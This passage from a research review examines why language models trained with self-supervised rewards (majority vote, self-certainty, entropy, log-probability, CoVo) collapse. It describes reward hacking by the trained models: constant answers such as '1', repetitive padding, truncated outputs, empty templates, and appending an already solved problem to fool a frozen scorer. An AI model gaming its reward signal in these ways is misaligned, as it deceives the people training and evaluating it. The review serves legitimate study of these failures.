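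Both models collapsed to a constant final answer, which is the only part of a response that a majority vote measures. Before that answer, the DAPO model wrote noise and the science model wrote correct physics. The models also differed in size, subject and algorithm, and in how often they saw each problem. The science model had been through its 1,024 problems about 53 times by step 846, while the DAPO model had barely begun its second pass.

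### How common the pattern is

Accuracy often falls under majority voting. In the weak-supervision study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra pretraining on mathematics, improved and kept its gains, on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward spiked on science questions, and then its performance dropped. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics while its reward rose. The study concludes that voting works only for models with strong pretraining in the subject. Such pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee success, since the model that ended up answering 1 to everything was also a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

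The choice of problems and the length of the run matter too. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse of the same 7B model on MATH-12k, an easier set of 12,000 problems, but only after more than two passes (over 1,500 steps). They saw no collapse in ten passes over 919 older AIME problems, but those passes took only about 575 steps, and the DAPO run was still near its peak at that point.

*Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a different self-supervised reward, tracked voting accuracy, the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. It declined sharply under majority-vote training in every setting the paper compares, including runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Voting accuracy is more informative than ordinary accuracy because it would stay the same if training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured for each question. The sharp decline means that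 wrong answers replaced correct ones as the most common.

Most of these results are curves of reward and accuracy. The evidence that the model gave the same answer to every question comes from the two runs with printed outputs, so this might be how majority-vote collapse usually ends, or only one of several outcomes.

### Agreement without accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured agreement directly. Their majority ratio is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer,

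$$r_{\text{maj}} = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{N},$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of rollouts with that answer and $N$ the number of rollouts for the question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, once with a majority vote and once with the correct answers. The ratio rose much faster under the vote. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

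Accuracy rose from 7.5% before training to 22.1% with voting, then plateaued rather than crashing. Training with correct answers reached 62.7%. If the ceiling was close to full agreement, the model had settled on the right answer to six or seven questions and a wrong answer to the other 23 or so. The rollouts for each question would then no longer differ in their answers, so voting would provide no further training signal.

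Yang, Xia and colleagues call this consistency reward hacking. They do not see the lucky hits described by Zuo and colleagues as a reason for optimism, and argue that the push towards consistency is a major cause of the early standstill. The curves support their claim about the standstill. The 40-point gap overstates the damage, because the run with correct answers was trained and tested on the same 30 questions and could partly memorise them. The gap was often much smaller for other models. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached 33.0% with voting and 34.1% with correct answers.

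The majority ratio, like per-question answer entropy, cannot distinguish a model that has a separate fixed answer for each question from one that outputs "1" for every question.

### Is a constant answer only extreme sharpening?

Every model gives some probability to "1" on almost any mathematics problem, so one could object that the collapsed model may be just the end point of sharpening, and that its constant answer need not be called exploitation.

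A result by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, gives the objection a precise form. Let $y^*$ be the answer to which the model gives the highest probability for a question $x$. Their Proposition 1 states that if training maximises the majority-vote reward by gradient ascent, then

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \to 1,$$

and that if $y^*$ is wrong, reward hacking follows. In effect, they say, the vote trains the model to maximise $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ whether or not $y^*$ is true. They use this to explain why accuracy collapses under majority voting, and in their introduction they warn that a model could deceive the vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

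The proposition doesn't predict the same answer to every question, because under it the model converges on whichever answer it initially favoured for each question, as in the theorem of He and colleagues. It doesn't predict a collapse in accuracy either. Average accuracy would end at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is normally higher than its average accuracy. Suppose the starting model is right on three questions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and its most frequent answer is correct on the first two. Its average accuracy is 33%, and sharpening would raise it to 67%. Shafayat and colleagues found on their own test sets that the majority answer was right more often than a single response, so sharpening alone should have made their model more accurate.

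So the model's most common answers must have changed, most likely because training on some questions changes the answers to others. Wilson and colleagues looked at held-out problems on which the majority answer was wrong. During majority-vote training, the majority answer to these problems became correct about three times as often as it would through resampling alone. The influence between questions helped in that case, but it can also spread a bad habit.

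Their analysis also suggests how a bad habit could take over. Split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the ground-truth update and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. In a large batch, the size of the misdirection relative to the ground-truth update approaches

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong vote, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of a single question's error and of its correct signal, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors, and the correct signals, of different questions point in the same direction. Early in training $\rho_g$ was about 0.02 and $\rho_e$ at most 0.0004, no more than for random rewards. With 30% wrong votes and errors as large as the signals, misdirection is then only about 4% of the ground-truth update.

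This would no longer hold if many questions received the same answer. When Wilson and colleagues corrupted rewards by a common rule, $\rho_e$ rose to about 0.045. With the other numbers unchanged, that raises misdirection to 45%. If 90% of the votes are also wrong, misdirection is larger than the ground-truth update. Votes for "1" on many questions plausibly have the same effect, because each makes the model more likely to write "1" whatever the question is, whereas a vote for 4046 makes that answer more likely on one problem and almost nowhere else. An answer that wins on a few per cent of the questions could spread to the rest in this way, slowly at first and then suddenly, which fits the abrupt jump in the DAPO run. But nobody has measured these quantities in a run that was collapsing, so this remains a conjecture.

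The reply to the objection, then, is that for most questions the constant answer was never the starting model's majority answer. None of these papers documents this directly. Doing so would require comparing the starting model's majority answer to each question with the collapsed model's answer, and neither Shafayat and colleagues nor the weak-supervision study lists those majority answers.

The inference is still strong. If "1" had been the starting model's most common answer on most DAPO problems, its voting accuracy would have been close to the share of problems whose answer really is 1, and training on its votes could hardly have doubled its accuracy on competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the starting model's majority answers, fixed in advance. Pure sharpening would converge to these same answers, and the run stayed stable.

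A looser version of the objection, that the collapse sharpened the distribution of the model's answers pooled across all questions, is harder to dismiss. Small numbers such as 0 and 1 are the answers to many different problems, so "1" could have been the most common answer overall even if it was the most common answer to few individual questions. This would help explain why the two models settled on 1 and 0 rather than, say, 4046. It would still not support general diversity loss as the explanation, because the wording in the DAPO run became more random as the answers collapsed.

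## Five rewards tested on one model

The two models that ended with a constant answer differed in size, subject and algorithm as well as in the text before the answer. A better test of whether the reward shapes the collapse would change only the reward. He and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five intrinsic rewards: the majority vote, self-certainty, negative token entropy, the log-probability of the response (which they call trajectory-level entropy) and the plain probability of the response. They averaged the entropy and the log-probability over the tokens of each response, which greatly affects the results.

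All the runs used GRPO. By default, each step had 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through the problems takes about 270 steps. Responses could be up to 7,168 tokens long. He and colleagues tracked accuracy on three competitions, token entropy, mean response length and a measure they call label accuracy.

He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward. The clearest difference was in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the collapse under the entropy, log-probability and probability rewards. Under self-certainty it kept entropy high and accuracy low, so 1.0 worked better for that reward, as it did for the vote. Separate tuning gives each reward a fair chance, but it makes the entropy levels of different runs hard to compare. The tuning doesn't explain the most important difference in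 the results, because the three rewards that did best at 1.2 later failed in opposite ways.

| Reward | How token probabilities enter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | They don't | Slow decline, no full collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Average over the response, counting every token in the vocabulary equally | Slow decline, no full collapse within one pass |
| Negative token entropy | Average over the response | Repetitive padding, falling entropy |
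| Log-probability | Average over the response | Repetitive padding, falling entropy |
| Probability | Product over the response | Very short responses, falling entropy |

The vote and self-certainty also kept higher label accuracy than the others, but label accuracy is defined differently for the vote. The vote's label accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, while for the other four rewards it is the share on which the highest-scoring rollout is correct. A vote combines eight rollouts, so it would often do better than one selected rollout even if the models were equally good. Self-certainty and the three other confidence rewards share a definition, so comparing them doesn't have this problem.

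### Why probability produces short responses

The probability reward is the product of the token probabilities, so every uncertain token lowers it. A 200-token response would need a probability of about 0.995 at every token to score as well as a 20-token response with 0.95 at every token.

GRPO turns this into a strong incentive to shorten responses. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.95, and one of eight rollouts has 20 tokens while the other seven have 200. The short one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, regardless of which are correct. A model can shorten its responses much more easily than it can become nearly certain of every step in a long calculation. In the probability run, mean response length and token entropy both fell, and the model ended up giving overly brief answers. He et al. describe this as reward hacking focused on length.

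They add that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. It does, but average log-probability was one of the other rewards in the same comparison, and that run ended in repetition.

### Why averages produce repetition

An average has the opposite weakness, because easily predicted tokens improve it, as in the earlier padding example. Average token entropy behaves like average log-probability. Suppose one other token has all the remaining probability at each position. Adding 200 repeated tokens at probability 0.999 to 20 tokens at 0.95 then lowers the average entropy from 0.20 to about 0.03.

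A phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so a model can produce such tokens by repeating itself. Zhao and colleagues note that low entropy often occurs with repetitive loops.

The probability and log-probability runs are the most informative pair in the comparison. If $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of a response with $T$ tokens, its probability is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t) = e^{T\bar\ell}.$$

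Probability and average log-probability therefore rank responses of equal length the same way, so the two rewards can rank responses differently only when the lengths differ. Yet one run ended with very short responses and the other with padded ones. If the model simply lost diversity regardless of the reward, dividing by the length should not have changed the result so much.

The comparison changes slightly more than the treatment of length. The exponential also changes the sizes of the rewards, so a single rollout can receive nearly all of the positive advantage under the probability reward. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues with the plain log-probability, described below, suggests that this extra difference did not shorten the responses.

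He and colleagues diagnosed repetition from the reward formulas and from curves of length, entropy and accuracy. For this comparison, they reported neither a repetition rate nor a count of distinct answers, so it is unclear how the padding reduced accuracy. The model may have repeated itself after giving the right answer, or it may have reached the length limit before answering, and a curve of mean length can't distinguish the two.

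### The same failures in other models

Zhao and colleagues ran similar comparisons while testing Intuitor, their self-certainty method, on the MATH problems. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced a lot of repetitive text and solved only 0.2% of GSM8K problems in a chat format. With negative token entropy as the reward, the repetition got worse, and after a few updates the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question.

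On its own, this result fits both explanations. A single repeated character has almost no entropy, so it receives close to the maximum reward, but it is also an almost total loss of diversity. Self-certainty, however, had the opposite effect on the same model. The nonsense became much rarer, and accuracy on GSM8K rose to 71.1%. Both rewards favor confidence, and the starting model already produced some nonsense in each case, so the choice of reward clearly mattered.

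Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which started in better condition, for two passes with each of the two rewards under identical settings. Both runs reached a similar peak accuracy. Accuracy then declined steadily under the negative-entropy reward as responses grew longer, but stayed near its peak under self-certainty. Each run lasted only about 120 steps, so the comparison shows that accuracy holds up longer under self-certainty, but not whether it would eventually decline there too.

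They also trained the 3B model on the log-probability of the whole response, without dividing by length. Response length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Since this reward has no exponential, the shortening must have come mainly from the sum over tokens. They write that the reward fell as well, which would be strange for a model exploiting it. The figure caption refers to accuracy instead, so they probably meant accuracy.

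When they divided the log-probability by length, the responses became longer and training became unstable. But they ran this version on the 1.5B model, whose existing tendency to repeat itself may have contributed. The entropy run is a better comparison for the shortening, because it used an average on the same 3B model and its responses also grew longer.

In both studies, length therefore changed in the direction the formula predicts. But all the models came from the Qwen family, and none had more than about three billion parameters. Training a larger model might raise the same rewards in other ways.

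### What the inventors of the entropy rewards reported

EM-RL as originally defined would probably not fail in the way that He and colleagues found under their "EM-RL" rewards. Agarwal and colleagues, who invented EM-RL, used sums over the tokens, which favour short responses over padded ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a log-probability reward identical to EM-RL's sequence-level reward shortened responses, although they used a different training algorithm.

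The sum also has a theoretical justification that the average lacks. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the sum of the token entropies along a sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the model's distribution over complete responses, if that entropy is finite.

A small example shows the effect of dividing by length. Suppose a model writes either "A" and stops, or "B" followed by "C" or "D", with equal chances at each choice. The three possible responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04. The summed token entropy is 0.69 for "A" and 1.39 for each of the longer responses, and its average, weighted by these probabilities, is also 1.04. Dividing by length, ignoring the marker that ends a response, gives 0.69 for all three, so the reward no longer includes the added uncertainty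 from the second choice in the longer responses.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on mathematics prompts without answers. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 41.6% with the sequence-level reward and to 42.9% with the token-level reward, compared with 42.1% for ground-truth training with GRPO. The researchers stopped training early based on a validation set, so the results don't show what would have happened after the peak.

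They emphasise different limits. Llama-3.1-8B improved less than the Qwen models on mathematics, perhaps because it was less capable at the start. Minimising entropy brought no improvement on a task that involves reasoning about individual people's values. They conclude that the method works best when a model's confidence correlates with correctness. That is a condition for the reward to be useful, but it leaves open what a model would write after long training on a reward that doesn't meet it.

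Prabhudesai and colleagues, who proposed RENT, did not observe a collapse either, but they warn that their method could fail badly if a model is overconfident. They mostly trained and tested on the same small sets of questions, and He and colleagues found that majority-vote training on very few problems is unusually stable. The good results with RENT therefore don't conflict with the repetition that He and colleagues saw on about 17,000 problems with essentially the same reward.

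### Why the vote and self-certainty decline slowly

Under a majority vote, neither padding nor brevity raises the reward by itself. The model has to make its final answers agree, and early in training the easiest way to do that is often to solve the problem. He and colleagues say that voting avoids "token-level artifacts" because it works on answers. The decline is slow, but even their longest-lasting majority-vote run eventually collapsed.

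Self-certainty is harder to explain. He et al. call it less aggressive because it compares each token distribution with the uniform one. But like the two rewards that produced repetition, it is an average over tokens, so padding should be able to raise it too. If the most likely token has probability $p$ and the other tokens in a large vocabulary share the rest equally, self-certainty at that position is approximately $-\log(1-p)$. This is 3.0 at $p = 0.95$ and 6.9 at $p = 0.999$, so adding 200 tokens at 0.999 to 20 at 0.95 would more than double the average.

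Real models don't divide the remainder equally, and self-certainty depends heavily on how they divide it, so repeated text might gain less self-certainty than this calculation suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-certainty favours long responses less than entropy does. That would account for the slow decline, but it is an empirical fact about language models, and from the formulas alone we would have expected padding in this run.

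Padding can occur under self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues moved to larger models, the 7B model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and more often as training went on. Training was smooth after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which one helped.

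The optimisation method also matters, because a reward can look safe under one method and fail under another. In ordinary policy-gradient training, self-certainty only determines which of the sampled responses become more likely. Zhao and colleagues also used self-certainty directly as a loss, so that each update changed the token probabilities to increase it. Self-certainty rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. This fits reward exploitation, because direct optimisation gives the model a quicker way to raise the score without producing better text.

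### The case for a more general loss

Token entropy fell under the entropy, log-probability and probability rewards, as both explanations predict. The majority vote is a better test because it does not use token probabilities. He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster under the vote than under ground-truth training, so some narrowing occurred that the reward did not directly measure.

This looks inconsistent with the random text that Shafayat and colleagues found after their majority-vote collapse. The two observations could come from different stages. Entropy may fall while the model settles on its answers, then rise once every rollout agrees and the wording no longer matters. This is only a guess, because the two runs used different models and algorithms.

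For self-certainty, Zhao and colleagues measured how much correctness varied among the responses to each question. The variation decreased during training, but ground-truth rewards reduced it to a similar level. They found no strong evidence that self-certainty narrowed the results more. However, correctness is a coarse measure of diversity, because seven wrong answers show no variation in correctness even if they are all different.

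The result that is hardest to explain by reward exploitation comes from another of their runs. They gave each response of Qwen2.5-3B a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the model's performance deteriorated severely. The reward did not depend on the response, so the model had nothing to exploit. Training can evidently damage a model even without a flawed proxy to exploit, and some of the damage under intrinsic rewards may have the same cause. But that cause does not explain why responses get shorter when the reward sums log-probabilities and longer when it averages them.

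## Self-certainty: short, confident outputs

When He and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward for training on mathematics, the model's performance declined only slowly. On programming problems, self-certainty led to the lowest final accuracy of the confidence rewards tested, and the model's responses shrank to less than a tenth of their original length.

These results come from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* by Jin, Zhao and colleagues. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason at length from 800,000 examples, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, so one pass through the training set took about 105 steps. They used no KL penalty and limited responses to 8,192 tokens.

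The study compared training on ground-truth rewards from test cases with training on four confidence rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy, log-probability and probability disparity, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. All four are averages over the response.

| | Step 10 | Step 100, four confidence rewards | Step 100, ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
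| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning-word density | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Trajectory entropy here is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. A value of 1.05 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.35, and a value of 0.10 corresponds to 0.90.

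Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems outside the training set, did not fall straight away. With the token-entropy reward, it reached 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that ground-truth training reached at step 100. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200.

Some of the early gain may have come from shortening the responses. They averaged 7,300 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so many probably reached the limit before the program was complete. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that were not trained this way. Wrong attempts often reached the maximum length while their self-certainty fell steadily, and attempts that stopped early were more likely to be right. A reward for self-certainty would therefore favour finishing sooner, which helps until the model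 starts leaving out reasoning it needs.

These responses were mainly short rather than repetitive. Jin and colleagues call the repetition severe, and it did increase at least seventeenfold, but the highest repetition ratio at step 100 was only 3%.

### Whether certainty still separates right from wrong

To check whether correct programs still scored higher than incorrect ones, Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem at step 105 and calculated a rank-biserial correlation. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, minus the chance that it scores lower. If the correct program scores higher in 70% of pairs and lower in the other 30%, the correlation is 0.4. A score unrelated to correctness gives 0.

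The model trained on self-certainty distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well than the model trained on ground truth did, on all four measures of confidence. Its scores had risen for both. Jin and colleagues conclude that this inflation undermines certainty as a reward. However, they compared two trained models, so part of the gap could exist because ground-truth training improved the distinction rather than because self-certainty training weakened it.

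Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH500, where the model trained on self-certainty separated its correct and incorrect answers better than the ground-truth model. Their training was shorter and started from a different model. The two results could both hold if the separation improves at first and fades later, but neither group tracked the separation over a single run.

### How an average can favour short text

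A model can raise an average by adding items above it or removing items below it. Averaged rewards can therefore lead to shorter outputs, even though they led to padding on mathematics.

Suppose a response has 80 tokens with a self-certainty of 30 and 20 hesitant tokens with a self-certainty of 15. The average is 27. If the model leaves out the 20 hesitant tokens, the average rises to 30, although the model is no more certain about the remaining tokens. The omitted tokens may be the ones that matter most. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that a minority of high-entropy tokens, about a fifth in its experiments, often determine which direction the reasoning takes.

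The starting length of code responses also made it easier to raise the average score by deleting tokens than by adding them. A response of 7,300 tokens with an average score of 23.8 has room for only 892 more tokens. Even if all of them scored 36, the average would rise only to 25.1. The trained models reached 30.6 to 36.2, which padding within the limit could hardly have achieved.

Nobody has directly tested this explanation of the shortening. Such a test would compare the certainty of the tokens that disappeared with that of the tokens that remained.

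The fall in reasoning words is indirect support if the measure is a density, as Jin and colleagues call it in their main text. In an appendix, they call it a count. A count would imply the opposite, because the words fell by about 60% while the responses shrank by almost 90%, so the remaining text would contain more of them per token. A density seems more likely, since a dozen such words would be very few for 7,300 tokens of reasoning.

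Evidence from mathematics is similar. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models on MATH, using self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. Transitional words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to have high entropy, became rarer during training. Response length also dropped suddenly for some combinations of model and reward.

Other results on mathematics fit the explanation less well. In the example above, removing the hesitant tokens reduces the variance of certainty within the response from 36 to 0. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, measured this variance in three models trained on self-certainty and found that it increased. On Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. If the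 models had only been deleting hesitant tokens, the variance would have fallen as the average rose.

Lu and colleagues also ranked the tokens of each response by certainty and based the reward on only one part of the ranking. Using the most certain tenth produced fast gains followed by a large decline. Using the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gains, and the run ended at about 60% accuracy, even though this reward should give the strongest incentive to delete uncertain tokens. On mathematics, increasing certainty on tokens that are already certain may therefore do more harm than deleting uncertain ones.

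One of their late responses fits this reading. The model lists the divisors of 284 and checks them repeatedly, but leaves out 142, although it had calculated 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same response. The response was long, and its self-certainty was higher than that of the best checkpoint's response.

### The same reward, longer responses

When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with self-certainty, its responses grew longer and were considerably longer than under ground-truth training. They suggest that working through an answer in more detail can increase a model's confidence in it.

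The subject matter can't explain the difference, because they saw the same tendency on code. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, first learned to write valid programs and then began to explain its reasoning before the program. This is almost the reverse of what Jin and colleagues saw.

The two studies differ in several other ways, so a third is useful. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) followed the Intuitor recipe closely in *Two is better than one*, but trained for up to 340 steps instead of 58.

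| Study | Model | Problems | KL penalty | Length limit | Steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 0.005 | 3,072 | 58 | Longer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Codeforces | 0.01 | 2,048 | 50 | More reasoning before the code |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 0.005 | 3,072 | 340 | From about 990 tokens to about 100 |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming | None | 8,192 | 200 | From about 7,300 tokens to about 600 |

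The KL penalty explains little. Jin and colleagues repeated their self-certainty run with a penalty of 0.005, and responses still shrank to about 1,460 tokens by step 80. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty from their MATH run, and accuracy on MATH500 was 59.8% instead of 61.2%. (Their text gives the default penalty as 0.005 and their table of settings as 0.0005, but with effects this small the discrepancy hardly matters.)

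The same distilled model again ended up with short, overconfident responses when Jin and colleagues doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens. The limit probably matters mainly relative to the length of the model's initial responses, as in the calculation above.

The starting model is a more plausible cause. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 writes thousands of tokens of hesitant reasoning, so there is a lot to cut. An ordinary base model starts with much shorter solutions and has more to gain from adding orderly steps. This would explain why output length moves in different directions early in training, although no experiment has varied the starting model alone.

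Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored higher on LiveCodeBench after self-certainty training (41.5%) than after ground-truth training (34.6%), and its responses shortened less. They attribute this to its greater capacity. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a larger model, shortened its responses about as much as the 1.5B model did.

Training duration is the best-supported explanation. In the long run by Joarder and colleagues, the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 72.9% at step 40, fell to 64.8% by step 80, and was zero from step 200. Token entropy had already fallen from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60. Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote longer responses in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, also peaked at step 40 and ended at zero, but it did not lose half its peak accuracy until step 280. A 58-step run would have ended before nearly all of the decline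 in accuracy.

The comparison has weaknesses. The length measurements come from the 1.5B model, which produces some repetitive nonsense at the start of training, so part of its shortening is an improvement. Both groups also lowered the learning rate gradually over the planned run. At step 58, the rate was close to zero for Zhao and colleagues' model but still close to its maximum for Joarder and colleagues' models. Stopping the long run at step 58 would therefore not reproduce the short one exactly.

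### What the short outputs contain

Joarder and colleagues print five responses from the 1.5B model at step 240. Each one announces a systematic approach, states a first step, such as determining Susan's weight, and then states it again. None carries out the step or gives an answer. The researchers selected the shortest failures, but report that the same opening appears in responses to most of the test set.

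They describe this as a fixed template, which is slightly too strong because the step varies with the question. It is Susan's weight in one response, Steve's age in another and Carl's weight in a third. The model still identifies something it needs to calculate, but it no longer calculates it. These responses contain more information about the question than the constant answers under majority voting did.

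A template of this kind scores high and has very little diversity. Its token entropy is between 0.03 and 0.17, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step. The reward does not require the output to contain an answer.

Random sampling did not recover the lost ability in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. From step 120 onwards, the model solved no GSM8K problem in eight attempts and no MATH500 problem in sixteen, even at a temperature of 1. Its correct solutions had practically disappeared, rather than just becoming less likely than the template.

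### A frozen scorer

In the runs above, the model being trained also supplied the probabilities for the reward, so it could raise its score just by becoming less diverse. If a frozen copy of the starting model calculates self-certainty instead, the trained model's own probabilities no longer enter the reward, and it has to write text that is predictable under the copy to raise its score.

Zhao and colleagues compared training against a frozen scorer with training against a changing one, using 224 responses per update instead of the usual 896. Around step 100, the model trained against the frozen scorer began to raise its reward by adding another, already solved problem after its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Training with the changing scorer remained stable.

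Adding an extra problem to the output is clear reward exploitation, because it pads the output with easily predicted text. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the program that extracts answers picked up the solution to the wrong problem, though Zhao and colleagues don't say so.

It is unknown whether the output was also low in diversity, because the paper reports neither its entropy nor whether the model added the same problem every time. The model could have added a different solved problem in each rollout and still received a high score. Only the high reward and low accuracy are established, and a loss of diversity is not needed to explain either.

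Zhao and colleagues conclude that a changing scorer prevents reward exploitation. This does not hold in general, since Joarder and colleagues also used a changing scorer and, in the longer runs, their models ended with empty templates. A frozen scorer seems to let the model use one particular exploit sooner, but with a changing scorer the model can still raise its score by becoming more certain of whatever it writes.

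### Why the shared failure on code is hard to interpret

At step 100, all four confidence rewards had produced short, low-entropy responses. General diversity loss predicts this similarity, since the choice of reward seems to have made little difference, but reward exploitation predicts a similar result because leaving out hesitant text raises all four rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that three of these rewards reduce entropy in an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for every choice, though the proof for log-probability also assumes a particular kind of update. Because all four rewards create nearly the same incentive, comparing them can't show whether that incentive matters.

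The ground-truth run is more informative because it used the same model, problems and algorithm. Its entropy fell only from 1.05 to 0.92, and its responses stayed above 5,000 tokens. Ground-truth training often reduces entropy somewhat, but if the narrowing did not depend on the reward, it should have been similar in all five runs.

The effects of the four rewards also diverged later in training. With the same 16 rollouts per problem, responses under token entropy, log-probability and probability disparity grew to about 8,000 tokens by steps 150 to 170, close to the limit, with almost no entropy. Responses under self-certainty were still about 600 tokens long at step 200. If these runs continue the ones in the table, the models trained on the other three rewards first cut text from their responses and then padded what was left.

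Jin and colleagues connect the direction of the collapse with the number of rollouts, because responses stayed short with 8 or 12 rollouts. Training time could also explain the short responses. Their self-certainty runs with 8 and 12 rollouts stopped by step 80, and if the runs with the other rewards also stopped by then, those runs ended before the padding would have appeared.

Joarder and colleagues compared rewards that have less in common. When they trained the same 1.5B model on the same problems with a reward for agreement between final answers, it failed in the opposite way. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, while entropy and response length rose. They ran each configuration only once, but a general loss of diversity would not raise token entropy under one reward and reduce it almost to zero under another.

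Even on code, the model trained on token entropy kept some variety after its responses had become much shorter. At step 80, it solved 14.0% of LiveCodeBench problems with one attempt and 26.5% with at least one of eight. If all eight attempts had been the same program, both figures would have been 14.0%. The ground-truth model improved from 17.9% to 30.8%, a proportionally smaller gain. Variety did decline on mathematics under probability disparity, where the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

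## Consistency checks and the formats that satisfy them

A majority vote uses only final answers, and confidence rewards depend only on token probabilities. Other self-rewarded methods go further by comparing the reasoning steps behind an answer, sorting answers by meaning, asking the model to verify its own solution, or having one copy of the model write questions for another. If reward exploitation explains the collapse, long training against any of these checks should produce outputs that pass it without solving anything. Researchers have documented this for models that judge solutions and for models that write questions. For most of the other checks, they have published warnings and safeguards but reported few actual failures.

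### Reading the answer

Any check on answers has to extract the answer first. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, rollouts without a readable answer were left out of the vote, so a few readable rollouts could decide the reward for a question. Suppose 30 of 32 rollouts on a hard problem reach the length limit in the middle of a calculation, and the other two simply give 1 as the boxed answer. The answer 1 wins the vote. Under the reward formula, those two rollouts earn 1 and the other 30 earn 0. RLOO then gives the two an advantage of +0.97 and the rest −0.06.

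The extractor accepts any fixed content in the box, whatever comes before it. Ground-truth training needs an extractor too, so extraction is not a flaw in itself. A boxed 1 with nothing before it earns the reward under a vote whenever enough other rollouts also answer 1, while under an answer key it earns the reward only on problems whose answer is 1.

### CoVo: agreement along the way

CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, makes the reward depend on the reasoning as well. It splits each rollout into $T$ steps, for example at line breaks. The state $s_i$ is the question plus the first $i$ steps. At each state, the method measures the model's distance from an answer $a$ of $m$ tokens:

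$$d(s_i, a) = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_i)}{m}.$$

A small distance means the model would assign this answer a high probability if it had to answer at that point. CoVo computes the distance to every distinct answer that the question's rollouts produced. *Consistency* is the share of states at which the rollout's own final answer is the nearest one. *Volatility* is the index of the last state at which another answer was nearer, divided by $T$. If a rollout has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and its own answer is nearest only at the last two, its consistency and volatility are both 0.4.

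On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones, so there is a real signal to start from. The reward pools the $G$ rollouts that share an answer:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{G}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i \,\big[\cos(\text{Vol}_i),\ \sin(\text{Vol}_i)\big] \right\|.$$

Unlike a vote, the formula does not reward an answer for being common, so a lone rollout can outscore a common answer. Volatility has no effect when all the rollouts in a group have the same volatility or the group has only one rollout, because the formula then reduces to average consistency.

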